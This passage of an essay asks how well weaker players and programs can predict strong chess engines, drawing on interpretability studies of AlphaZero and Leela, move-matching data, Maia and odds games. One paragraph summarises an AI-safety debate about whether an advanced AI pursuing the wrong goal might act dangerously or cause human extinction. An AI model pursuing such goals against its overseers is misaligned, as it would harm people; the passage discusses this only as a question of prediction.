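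The novice's answer seems to be a prediction, because it comes before the move, it could turn out to be wrong, and the novice has a good reason to believe it. It still seems to be one even though the copy made the decision first and the novice only looked at the answer, since an astronomer who uses a computer to predict the date of an eclipse also reads the answer off a screen.

The astronomer can explain more than the novice. The astronomer knows that the date depends on the Moon's orbit and not on its colour. The novice can change a setting and run the program again, but can't say beforehand which changes will matter. The novice understands that the same program with the same input gives the same output, which justifies a belief about the next move without any knowledge of chess.

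The novice also can't tell from the copy alone who will win. Before the first move, Stockfish scores the position as nearly equal, because it searches on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. If the novice used this score to forecast a game between Stockfish and a club player, they would expect a close game. To predict the club player's defeat mechanistically, they would also need a model of the club player. They could instead run a hundred games between the copy and the club player and count the wins, but that would be statistical prediction.

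### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Anyone who can read Stockfish's search code can follow its steps. A trained neural network is harder to follow because its steps are millions of multiplications and additions that nobody wrote for a stated purpose. Researchers have tried to work out what some of those steps do.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an expected result. A search then uses the network repeatedly to explore possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network without the search.

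They used probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a fact about the position, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate, from the numbers inside the network. They probed for parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and, for most concepts, tested them on another 30,000. To check that the network's training had made the difference, they also tried to estimate the same facts from the raw position and from an untrained network.

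Many human chess concepts could be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it had trained without any human games. The 2021 version of the study reports that a probe could estimate Stockfish 8's overall score with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover.

In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish 8 did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest this is because the two programs search differently. Stockfish automatically looks further ahead during exchanges, so its evaluation doesn't have to allow for the next capture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to do some of the looking ahead.

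This kind of knowledge could help predict the result. Many concepts were hard to recover from the network until about 32,000 steps into training, when they quickly became easier. Someone who knew only this might have guessed that the network from step 32,000 would beat the one from step 16,000, and it won all 100 of their games. But they could have made the same guess from the amount of training, without looking inside either network.

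The study is less useful for predicting moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black often chooses between a knight move and a pawn move on the third turn. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the knight move probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7% and strongly preferred the pawn move. Knowing how DeepMind built and trained AlphaZero therefore wouldn't be enough to predict which move a particular network favoured. Even with a network's probabilities for White's first move, someone would need an average of 2.86 yes-or-no answers to identify a move drawn from them, compared with 4.3 if all 20 moves were equally likely. AlphaZero's search may also lead it to play a different move from the network's first choice.

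### Look-ahead inside Leela

Information that a probe finds in a network can have no effect on the network's moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess network with adjustable skill, treats whether the network contains information and whether that information affects its moves as separate questions. The study changes the network's internal calculations to see what happens to the moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its search to find out whether the network had learned to look ahead without it. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player to move has a single winning move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

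Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the numbers for one square from the altered puzzle's run into the original's. If the network then gave the correct move a lower probability, it had been relying on the numbers that were replaced.

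The square where the player's *next* piece would land mattered far more than most others. Replacing its numbers partway through the calculation had an average effect that would reduce a 50% probability to 13%. For the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the average effect would reduce 50% to only about 37%.

Another test set to zero just one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. This number controlled the flow from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the change had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Nobody could have predicted this from a rating, because no recorded game includes a version of Leela with this number set to zero.

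A probe given the landing square of the first move identified the landing square of the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar probe on an untrained network. In a sense the probe predicts a move, but only after someone runs Leela on the position, and the puzzles were chosen because Leela solves them. The study doesn't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions or identify the exact procedure Leela uses.

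*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. How it does so depends heavily on the position, which makes it harder to predict a particular move from the fact that the network looks ahead.

Look-ahead can also work without deciding the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles it calls "forgotten", to see whether look-ahead fails there or something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. Someone who correctly identified the look-ahead mechanism could therefore still predict the wrong move.

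More recent work tries to describe more of the network at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's main components with approximations in which only a few parts are active at a time, which makes it easier to trace what leads to a move. In one detailed case, they found tactical considerations they could check by experiment. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that one component of Maia-3, a network trained to copy human moves, helped suppress aimless knight moves. A person who knew this could predict that removing the component would produce more of these moves, but not when the next one would occur.

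### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn to find AlphaZero's moves. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the lines its search selected from the lines it rejected. They kept only patterns that they could teach to an earlier version of the network and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The teaching requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

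Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the remaining patterns. The 2023 version of the study names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
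|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's explanations, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the training may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. But the scores may understate what the players learned. According to the 2023 version, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

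This is the best evidence in these studies that studying a network's internals can help a person predict its moves. The help was indirect, because the researchers used the network's internal numbers to choose the lessons, while the grandmasters studied chess positions. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero by getting better at finding its moves, as the copying argument would suggest, and a club player would have much more to learn to do the same.

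### The three approaches compared

The first two accounts both predict from a player's goal and how well it chooses, so they can share a row.

| Approach | What the forecaster needs | What it forecasts | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | A record of past results | The result, as an expected score | The new game differs from the old ones in a way that matters |
| Intentional | The player's goal and some idea of its competence | The result, and any move the forecaster can see is best | The goal is wrong, the player malfunctions or the forecaster can't find the best move |
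| Mechanistic | The program and its settings, with enough time or computing power to follow the steps | The next move, and the effect of changing a part | The timing or random numbers differ, or the steps are too complicated to follow |

Suppose Stockfish runs on a very slow computer. Its usual rating will be too high, but you can't tell from the rating alone by how much. Someone taking the intentional stance will still expect it to try to win. Someone who knows how its search works can predict that it will look less far ahead and miss deeper traps, but will need test games to measure how many rating points it loses.

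The club player can therefore estimate the probability of losing from past results and use a little knowledge of how the opponent works to judge whether those results still apply.

### Whether past success explains future success

The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues that calling a system an agent means only that the intentional stance predicts it well. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, broadly accepted this as an account of what people mean by "agent", but objected that we still need to know why the stance works and why it should go on working in situations nobody has observed.

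Shah was concerned with arguments that an advanced AI system might cause human extinction. People who make these arguments often predict that the system would behave in new and dangerous ways because it was pursuing the wrong goal. None of the behaviour observed so far involves human extinction, so the stance's success to date doesn't by itself justify predicting extinction. Shah thought the argument needed further support, such as details of how the system works, trends in the evidence, or an account of the kinds of system that training tends to produce.

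One reply was that we could require the intentional stance to predict behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. On this view, building such a model would take further assumptions about the system's internal workings, but these would add to the intentional stance, which would still explain what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed, so the two sides differed little about what the stance can justify. The objection still applies to anyone who relies on the stance alone.

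Suppose two chess programs have each won a thousand games against opponents who always used the same few openings. One searches from whatever position is on the board, while the other looks up stored replies and moves at random when it has none. The intentional stance has worked equally well for both so far. But if the next opponent plays an unusual opening, the first program will probably win and the second will probably lose. To predict this difference, we have to know something about how the programs work.

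Stockfish's record is better evidence than this. Most chess games soon reach a position that neither player has seen before, so Stockfish's wins already show that it can handle unfamiliar positions.

Mechanistic predictions also rely on the past. The novice with a copy of Stockfish assumes that the program hasn't changed and that the computer will run it as it did yesterday. But the club player can answer most of Shah's question about chess without reading the code. Knowing that Stockfish calculates afresh from each position helps a great deal, because it gives a reason to expect good moves even in positions nobody has reached before.

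## How well weaker predictors guess stronger players' moves

The copying argument implies that a club player who expects to lose almost every game can guess at most about 88% of Stockfish's moves. The real figure could be anywhere below that, so it has to be measured. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a predictor's first guess is the move the player makes. Random guessing among 30 legal moves, Shannon's figure for a typical position, would score about 3%.

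### People guessing the next move

Van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2005), in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise*, introduced the Amsterdam Chess Test, which includes a task called predict-a-move. At a 1998 tournament, 259 Dutch players spent about an hour on the test between rounds. In the prediction task, they saw positions from a single real game. They guessed the next move, saw the move actually played, and then guessed again. Because they saw the real move each time, a wrong guess didn't lead them into a different game, as it would if they were imitating a player in a game of their own.

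The test also has a choose-a-move task, in which players get 30 seconds to find the best move in a position. In *Science of Chess*, the cognitive scientist bjbalas (2024) explains that these positions usually have one move that is far better than the rest, whereas positions in an ordinary game often have several moves that are about equally good. The prediction task includes more positions of this second kind.

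bjbalas reports that scores on the parts of the test generally correlated well with players' Elo ratings over the ten years around 1998, although some parts did much better than others. A statistical analysis of the main tasks also found a single underlying factor, which suggests that people who were good at guessing moves tended to be good at choosing them. But the tasks that stood out as quick measures of strength were choosing a move and, to a lesser extent, remembering positions. Guessing may be a noisier measure because a strong player can find an excellent move and still be wrong about which one the person in the game preferred.

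Van der Maas and Wagenmakers also found that scores predicted ratings better when they included response times, especially for easy questions. If nearly everyone can find an easy move, speed may be the main difference between strong and weak players.

These results support a link between skill and guessing moves correctly, but a correlation doesn't measure how many of a much stronger player's moves a club player would get right. One game is also a small sample of positions.

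### Engines guessing their opponent's reply

Many engines keep searching during their opponent's turn, which programmers call pondering. The engine typically guesses the opponent's move and starts working on its reply. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Pondering* cites an estimate by Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, that about half of these guesses are correct.

In a 2009 forum discussion, *Pondering?*, Hyatt said that his program seemed to guess its opponent's move correctly over 60% of the time in most games. Another participant, Dann Corbit, cited statistics from the engine testers at CCRL and said that most engines appeared to guess at least half of their opponents' moves correctly.

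Counts from individual games vary more widely. In *Ponder hit rate of the "Litos" to Rybka 3/4*, IWB counted by hand the correct guesses an engine called Fire made in two games from around 2010. Six years later, another forum member wrote a script to count correct guesses in two games between Stockfish 8 and Komodo 10.2 that IWB had posted in *Ponder HIT / MISS rate detection?*.

| Engine guessing | Opponent | Games | Correct guesses |
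|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Rybka 4 | 1 | 53 of 99 (54%) |
| Fire | Stockfish 1.7.1 | 1 | 37 of 93 (40%) |
| Stockfish 8 | Komodo 10.2 | 2 | 74 of 102 (73%) |
| Komodo 10.2 | Stockfish 8 | 2 | 71 of 103 (69%) |

IWB, who runs a rating list for chess engines, watched a couple of thousand games and was surprised by how many of Rybka's moves Fire and its relatives guessed correctly. These engines beat most opponents but did especially well against Rybka, and IWB thought this was because the correct guesses saved them time.

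Hyatt's explanation was that engines guess each other's moves more often when they have similar designs. Many positions have several equally good moves, and similar programs tend to choose the same one, while equally strong programs that work differently often choose different ones. Another participant expected two perfect engines to guess nearly 100% of each other's moves, but even perfect engines could choose different moves when several lead to the same result.

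Engines with a common ancestor can also come to choose different moves. In a comparison by the chess software site rebel13.nl, Fruit 2.1 chose the same move as its descendant Toga 3.0 about 64% of the time, and the same move as another descendant, Fruit 2.3, only 59% of the time.

### Whether the stronger engine guesses better

Hyatt also explained why an engine can't perfectly predict even a copy of itself. Suppose both copies search 20 half-moves ahead, where a half-move is a move by one side. The first copy's search includes its own move, so it predicts the reply by searching only 19 half-moves from the opponent's turn, while the opponent searches 20. In Hyatt's tests, searching one half-move deeper changed the engine's choice about 15% of the time, so he expected a copy to guess correctly about 85% of the time. Someone else in the discussion doubted that the 15% figure applied to every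 engine, and suggested that Rybka would change its choice less than 10% of the time and Stockfish more than 20%.

We can extend Hyatt's reasoning to copies of an engine that search to different depths. Suppose each extra half-move of depth changes the engine's choice 15% of the time, and the engine never goes back to a move it has rejected.

| Depth of the guessing engine's search | Gap between its guess and the opponent's search | Correct guesses |
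|---|---|---|
| One half-move deeper than the opponent's | 0 | 100% |
| The same | 1 | 85% |
| One half-move shallower | 2 | 72% |
| Four half-moves shallower | 5 | 44% |
| Nine half-moves shallower | 10 | 20% |

Real engines sometimes return to an earlier choice, so the lower figures are probably underestimates. But the table shows why being stronger can help. An engine that searches much deeper than its opponent can run an extra, shallower search to work out what the opponent's search will find, while the weaker engine can't search deeper in the same time.

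We can't tell how large this effect is from the counts in real games. Stockfish 8 and Komodo 10.2 were close in strength and drew both games. IWB thought that engines of different strengths would probably guess fewer of each other's moves, but had no figures. Fire usually beat both Rybka and Stockfish, but in one game against each, it guessed far more of Rybka's moves than Stockfish's. This fits Hyatt's explanation about design better than a simple effect of strength, although two games are weak evidence.

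### Correct guesses on easy moves

The programmer H. G. Muller argued in *Pondering?* that the proportion of correct guesses can be misleading, because engines tend to guess the obvious moves. If there is only one way to recapture a queen, the opponent will play it at once and the guess will be right. When an opponent thinks for a long time, a deeper search has often led it to switch to a different move, so the guess will probably be wrong.

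Muller made up an example in which an engine guesses 30 of 50 moves correctly. The opponent spends one second on each of those 30 moves and 15 seconds on each of the other 20. The engine guesses 60% of the moves correctly but spends 91% of its pondering time on wrong guesses.

The records of the two games between Stockfish and Komodo include the time spent on each move. In the first game, the engines averaged 1 minute 37 seconds on moves their opponent had guessed and 2 minutes 45 seconds on moves their opponent had missed. Part of the difference comes from a single move that took 14 minutes, but without it the average for missed moves is still 2 minutes 16 seconds. Missed moves made up 29% of the moves and took 41% of the time. This game shows the pattern Muller described, but much less strongly than his example.

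Another programmer in *Pondering?* said that engines also guess more moves correctly when one side is clearly winning, because a program is then less likely to change its choice of move. By that stage, the moves usually matter less to the result.

Daniel Shawul, who was also writing an engine, warned that wrongly guessing a strong opponent's move usually means trouble. Yudkowsky similarly claims that a surprising move from a stronger player is bad news, but Shawul gave a more specific reason. If the opponent searches one half-move deeper, the guess rests on a search two half-moves shallower than the opponent's.

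### Networks trained on human games

Chess engines look for the best move, which often isn't the move a person will play. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves. They trained each network on 12 million games from the online chess site Lichess, using games by players rated around 1100 for the first, 1200 for the second, and so on up to 1900.

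The Maia networks correctly predicted between 46% and 52% of moves, depending on the network and the players' ratings. Each network was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on. The lowest accuracy, 46%, came from using the network trained on players rated 1900 to predict the moves of players rated 1100.

Later networks have been somewhat more accurate. Maia-2 (2024), which uses one network for players of all levels, predicted about 53% of moves correctly on average. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reported about 56% for Allie, a larger network.

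The chess master Yosha Iglesias tried using a language model instead. Iglesias explains in *Oracle* that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct can continue the written record of a game, and that its probabilities for the next piece of text can serve as probabilities for the next move. The model's training data ended in 2021, but it did just as well on later games. Iglesias's program, Oracle, adjusts the model's probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations, the players' ratings and the time limit.

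Iglesias tested these predictors on games between players rated about 900 in the online event Pogchamps, on fast games between Carlsen and Nakamura, and on the 2023 world championship match between Ding Liren and Ian Nepomniachtchi.

| Games | Stockfish's best move | GPT-3.5 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogchamps 2023 | 40% | 56.5% | 57% |
| Carlsen against Nakamura | – | 60% | 61.5% |
| World championship 2023 | 59.5% | 54% | 62.5% |

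Iglesias makes no scientific claims for these tests, but in them GPT-3.5 guessed three out of five moves by two of the world's best grandmasters. It was a much weaker player than they were, though stronger than the Pogchamps amateurs. Other testers estimated its rating at about 1750 to 1800, and one found that it tried to make an illegal move in about 16% of games. A typical club player might guess fewer moves correctly, since GPT-3.5 had learned from millions of games.

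### Whether strong players are harder to predict

Stockfish matched 59.5% of the moves in the world championship, far more than in the amateur games and well above the 47% that Regan found for players rated about 2050. Both differences fit the noisy-choice rule, under which strong players are easier to predict for anyone who knows how good each move is.

In one of Iglesias's examples, Black faces a simple checkmate threat that most beginners learn early on. When Iglesias had Oracle predict Black's move as if Kasparov were playing Black against Carlsen with plenty of time, it gave the best defence a 99.5% chance of being played. For a fast game between players rated about 600, it gave a 29% chance to a move that loses immediately.

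GPT-3.5, a much weaker player than those whose moves it was predicting, did better on the fast games between Carlsen and Nakamura than on the amateur games, but worst of all on the world championship. Iglesias thinks this is because it can recognise familiar patterns but can't calculate. Players in a fast game rely heavily on their first impressions, whereas players with hours to think can reject an attractive move after finding a flaw in it. Adding Stockfish's evaluations improved GPT-3.5's accuracy by only half a percentage point on the amateur games, but by 8.5 points on the world championship.

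The three sets of games also differ in their openings and in how many people played, so we can't attribute the whole pattern to skill and thinking time. But the pattern is what we would expect if strong players become harder to predict mainly when the predictor can't see why their moves are good.

Even top players make predictable mistakes. In the final game of the 2023 championship, Oracle gave a 37% chance to a queen move that was a serious blunder, more than it gave any other move. Nepomniachtchi played it and lost the game.

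How predictable the moves are also depends on the players' goals. At the 2023 World Blitz Championship, Daniil Dubov and Nepomniachtchi had arranged a draw beforehand and spent the game moving their knights around. When each player had made only one knight move, the three moves Oracle rated most likely were the same as Stockfish's three best. By the 12th move, Oracle had evidence from the earlier moves that this wasn't an ordinary game, and it correctly predicted that Dubov would retreat a knight to its starting square, which would normally be a blunder.

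### How averaging out errors improves play

A network trained to predict weak players' moves can play better than they do. The Maia network trained on players rated around 1100 has been rated several hundred points higher on Lichess. Iglesias found something similar with the Pogchamps games, in which the players blundered much more often than either GPT-3.5 or Oracle predicted.

Suppose we ask 100 weak players to choose a move in the same position. Forty choose the best move, and the other 60 divide equally among six blunders. The best move is the most common answer, even though most of the players blunder. A network that learned these proportions and always played the most common move would play perfectly here, but it would correctly predict only 40 of the 100 players' moves.

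Averaging doesn't help if the players make the same mistake. Suppose 45 of 100 players choose the same tempting blunder, 40 choose the best move and the other 15 split equally among three other blunders. The network would then play the tempting blunder. Iglesias makes the same distinction between predictable and unpredictable blunders and gives an example of each from the Pogchamps games.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this effect directly. They trained networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. They varied a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a network favours its most likely move. Applying a temperature *T* means raising each move's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the network chooses moves in the proportions it has learned. Near zero,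 it almost always plays the most likely one.

The table shows how often the network would find the best move in the two invented positions.

| Temperature | Players make different mistakes | Many players make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At low temperatures, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly outperform them. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in the games. If the stronger players' remaining mistakes are more alike, averaging removes fewer of them.

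The imitator in Yudkowsky's thought experiment plays at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it would always play the forecaster's best guess. In the three-move example, it would then win as often as the forecaster, but less often than the expert.

A network can be stronger than the players it predicts. Maia and Zhang's networks learned to predict weak players and became stronger than a typical one, because they could combine what many players knew. This is consistent with the copying argument, which says only that someone who can predict a player's every move can play *at least* as well as that player.

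### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach a network to play like Stockfish 16, a much stronger engine. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), they took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They used the resulting examples, about 15 billion in total, to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network has 270 million adjustable settings. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the highest-valued one, without searching ahead.

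The network chose the same move as Stockfish in about 69% of test positions and solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299.

Ruoss and colleagues suggested that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. People also tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on, which gives the network more chances to make mistakes.

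Some of the network's weaknesses come from its input, which is only the current position. It can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. It can also fail to finish games that it is winning easily. If several moves all have a 99% chance of winning, it may keep switching plans from one turn to the next. The researchers got around this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

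The network matched more than two-thirds of Stockfish's moves, but in games between programs it was roughly 400 rating points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it. According to the Elo formula, it would score only about 9% against that version. Later in 2024, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported that a better-designed transformer could match the network's strength using about a thirtieth of the computation.

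### What the wrong guesses cost

Two predictors can be almost equally accurate but differ a lot in how bad their wrong guesses are. In the games between Carlsen and Nakamura, GPT-3.5 was only 1.5 percentage points less accurate than Oracle. But about 5.5% of the moves GPT-3.5 predicted were blunders, compared with about 3% for Oracle and 2.5% for the players themselves. Iglesias counts a move as a blunder if it reduces the player's expected score by more than 0.2.

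At GPT-3.5's blunder rate of 5.5%, a player would average 2.2 blunders over 40 moves, compared with one at the players' rate of 2.5%. If blunders are independent, the chance of playing 40 moves without one is about 10% at GPT-3.5's rate and about 36% at the players' rate.

GPT-3.5 would guess about 24 of those 40 moves correctly and 16 incorrectly. It would predict only about two blunders, so most of its wrong guesses must be less damaging moves. Someone who counted only the correct guesses would therefore see little of the gap between GPT-3.5 and a top grandmaster.

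Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they lowered the temperature. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where the network became much more likely to play a good move. In many other positions, lowering the temperature made little difference.

A club player may therefore predict a large share of Stockfish's moves, including recaptures, forced replies and familiar opening moves. Their forecast of the result depends more on the few positions where their choice would be a serious mistake and Stockfish's would not. The club player doesn't need to know which positions those will be, as long as a game usually contains at least one.

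## When the stronger player does not win

All four accounts predict that Stockfish will beat a club player, so we don't learn from that result which account is right. The accounts are easier to tell apart when a favourite loses, or when a player wins from a position that looked hopeless.

### An amateur against Stockfish without its queen

A strong chess player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. In 2023 the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried to find out how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up before an amateur could beat it. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. In a game without odds, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million.

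| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game |
| A rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later |
| Two bishops | Two wins and two losses |
| Its queen | One loss in ten games |

titotal's plan at queen odds was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop or knight 3, pawn 1), titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, which is 30% more. Exchanging all the bishops and knights leaves 27 against 18, which is 50% more, and Stockfish then has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it starts in a corner and usually joins the game late. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the material.

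Someone who relied on Stockfish's rating would have predicted that its opponent would lose at every handicap. Considering Stockfish's goal and competence works better, since a missing queen clearly makes winning much harder, but it isn't enough to determine whether a queen outweighs 2,400 rating points. Someone who knew how Stockfish searches could also have predicted that it wouldn't set traps for an 1100 player, because it assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. They would still have needed test games to learn that the 1100 player could win with a queen handicap but not with a rook handicap.

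The number of rating points a forecaster should subtract for a missing piece depends on how strong the player is. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that a knight is worth around 1,000 points to a player close to international master level (one title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weaker players are more likely to lose their extra piece later in the game.

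### Leela's results at odds

Leela, the engine whose look-ahead Jenner and colleagues studied, is about as strong as Stockfish in ordinary chess. According to the VnExpress news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, the ordinary version gave grandmaster David Navara knight odds in March 2024 and lost 7–3. Leela's developers then tuned its network for odds using knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*), and the results since then have been very different.

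| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 out of 18 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, 2025 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 out of 8 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5 out of 9 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 out of 16 |
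| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 out of 59 |
| A rook | Players in Jerusalem rated 1900 to 2463, 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 |
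| A queen | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess for one-minute games, 2024–25 | 1 minute | 363 out of 446 |

Benjamin's match was the first knight-odds exhibition at a classical (slow) pace, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Leela moved almost instantly throughout. Kaufman, who runs Leela's odds-playing versions on his home computers, reports Benjamin's result, Caruana's result and the queen-odds total in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). In another thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), he writes that Nakamura expected the missing rook to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose.

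Xiong's result is an exception. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 games. Leela gave up its queen for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with an extra second per move, and only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead. A challenge without both knights began in March 2026.

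Humans playing Leela at odds do much better with more time. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela's results without a rook corresponded to a rating of 2909 against the top grandmasters in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games. The write-up estimates that, in slow games, an even match needs a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. At queen odds in blitz, a human needs to be close to international master level. So titotal, who easily beat Stockfish at queen odds, would probably lose most blitz games to Leela at the same odds.

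Some of the online results may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning often stop or choose harder odds, while people who keep losing stay interested. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. The Jerusalem event is better evidence because players had plenty of time and a cash incentive to use it. Most of the rook-odds players there were aged 12 to 23, and their ratings may have lagged behind their ability, so Leela may have done even better than its score suggests.

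The difference between Stockfish and Leela at queen odds is hard to explain with ratings or goals, because both engines have similar ordinary ratings and both try to win. To predict these games, a forecaster needs results from other odds games or some knowledge of how each engine chooses its moves.

### Why assuming perfect replies can cost games

Suppose an engine playing without its queen has two possible moves. A quiet move gives it a 5% chance of winning whatever the opponent replies. The other sets a trap, which gives it a 1% chance if the opponent finds the one good reply and a 50% chance otherwise. An engine that assumes the best reply compares 5% with 1% and plays the quiet move. But if the opponent misses the good reply 40% of the time, the trap wins 20.6% of the time. The trap is the better choice against anyone who misses the reply more than about 8% of the time.

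*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this effect in Leela. As Leela's standard search runs, it spends more of its effort on the opponent's best replies. After a set number of visits to a position, Joshi's version stops updating its estimate of how often the opponent will choose each reply. It keeps searching its own moves more deeply but still treats the opponent as fallible. Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent.

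| Positions searched per move | Wins with the standard search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, 25 times as much searching made Leela play worse. Someone who knew only that engines usually get stronger with more search would have predicted the opposite. This is a good case for a mechanistic model, although Joshi's explanation came after people had noticed the problem. The explanation also implied that the decline would disappear if the search kept treating the opponent as imperfect, and it did.

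Leela also avoids exchanges, even when that means making an objectively worse move. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who favours rock. Choosing paper wins more often against this opponent than the safe strategy of choosing at random, but it risks losing to someone who notices. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves. But not all of Leela's success comes from exploiting human weaknesses. Kaufman points out that avoiding equal exchanges is a good strategy against any opponent for the side with less material, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

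Keeping the game complicated also gives the stronger player more chances to catch up. In the earlier model of small advantages, the stronger player gained an average of 0.25 units per turn, with a random spread of one unit. Suppose the weaker player starts with a lead of 10 units.

| Turns | Stronger player's average gain | Random spread | Stronger player overcomes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1% |
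| 20 | 5 | 4.5 | 13% |
| 40 | 10 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 87% |

The weaker player therefore wants a short game with few difficult decisions, which titotal tried to get by exchanging pieces. Another reason to exchange, which the model leaves out, is that a material lead becomes more useful as fewer pieces remain.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

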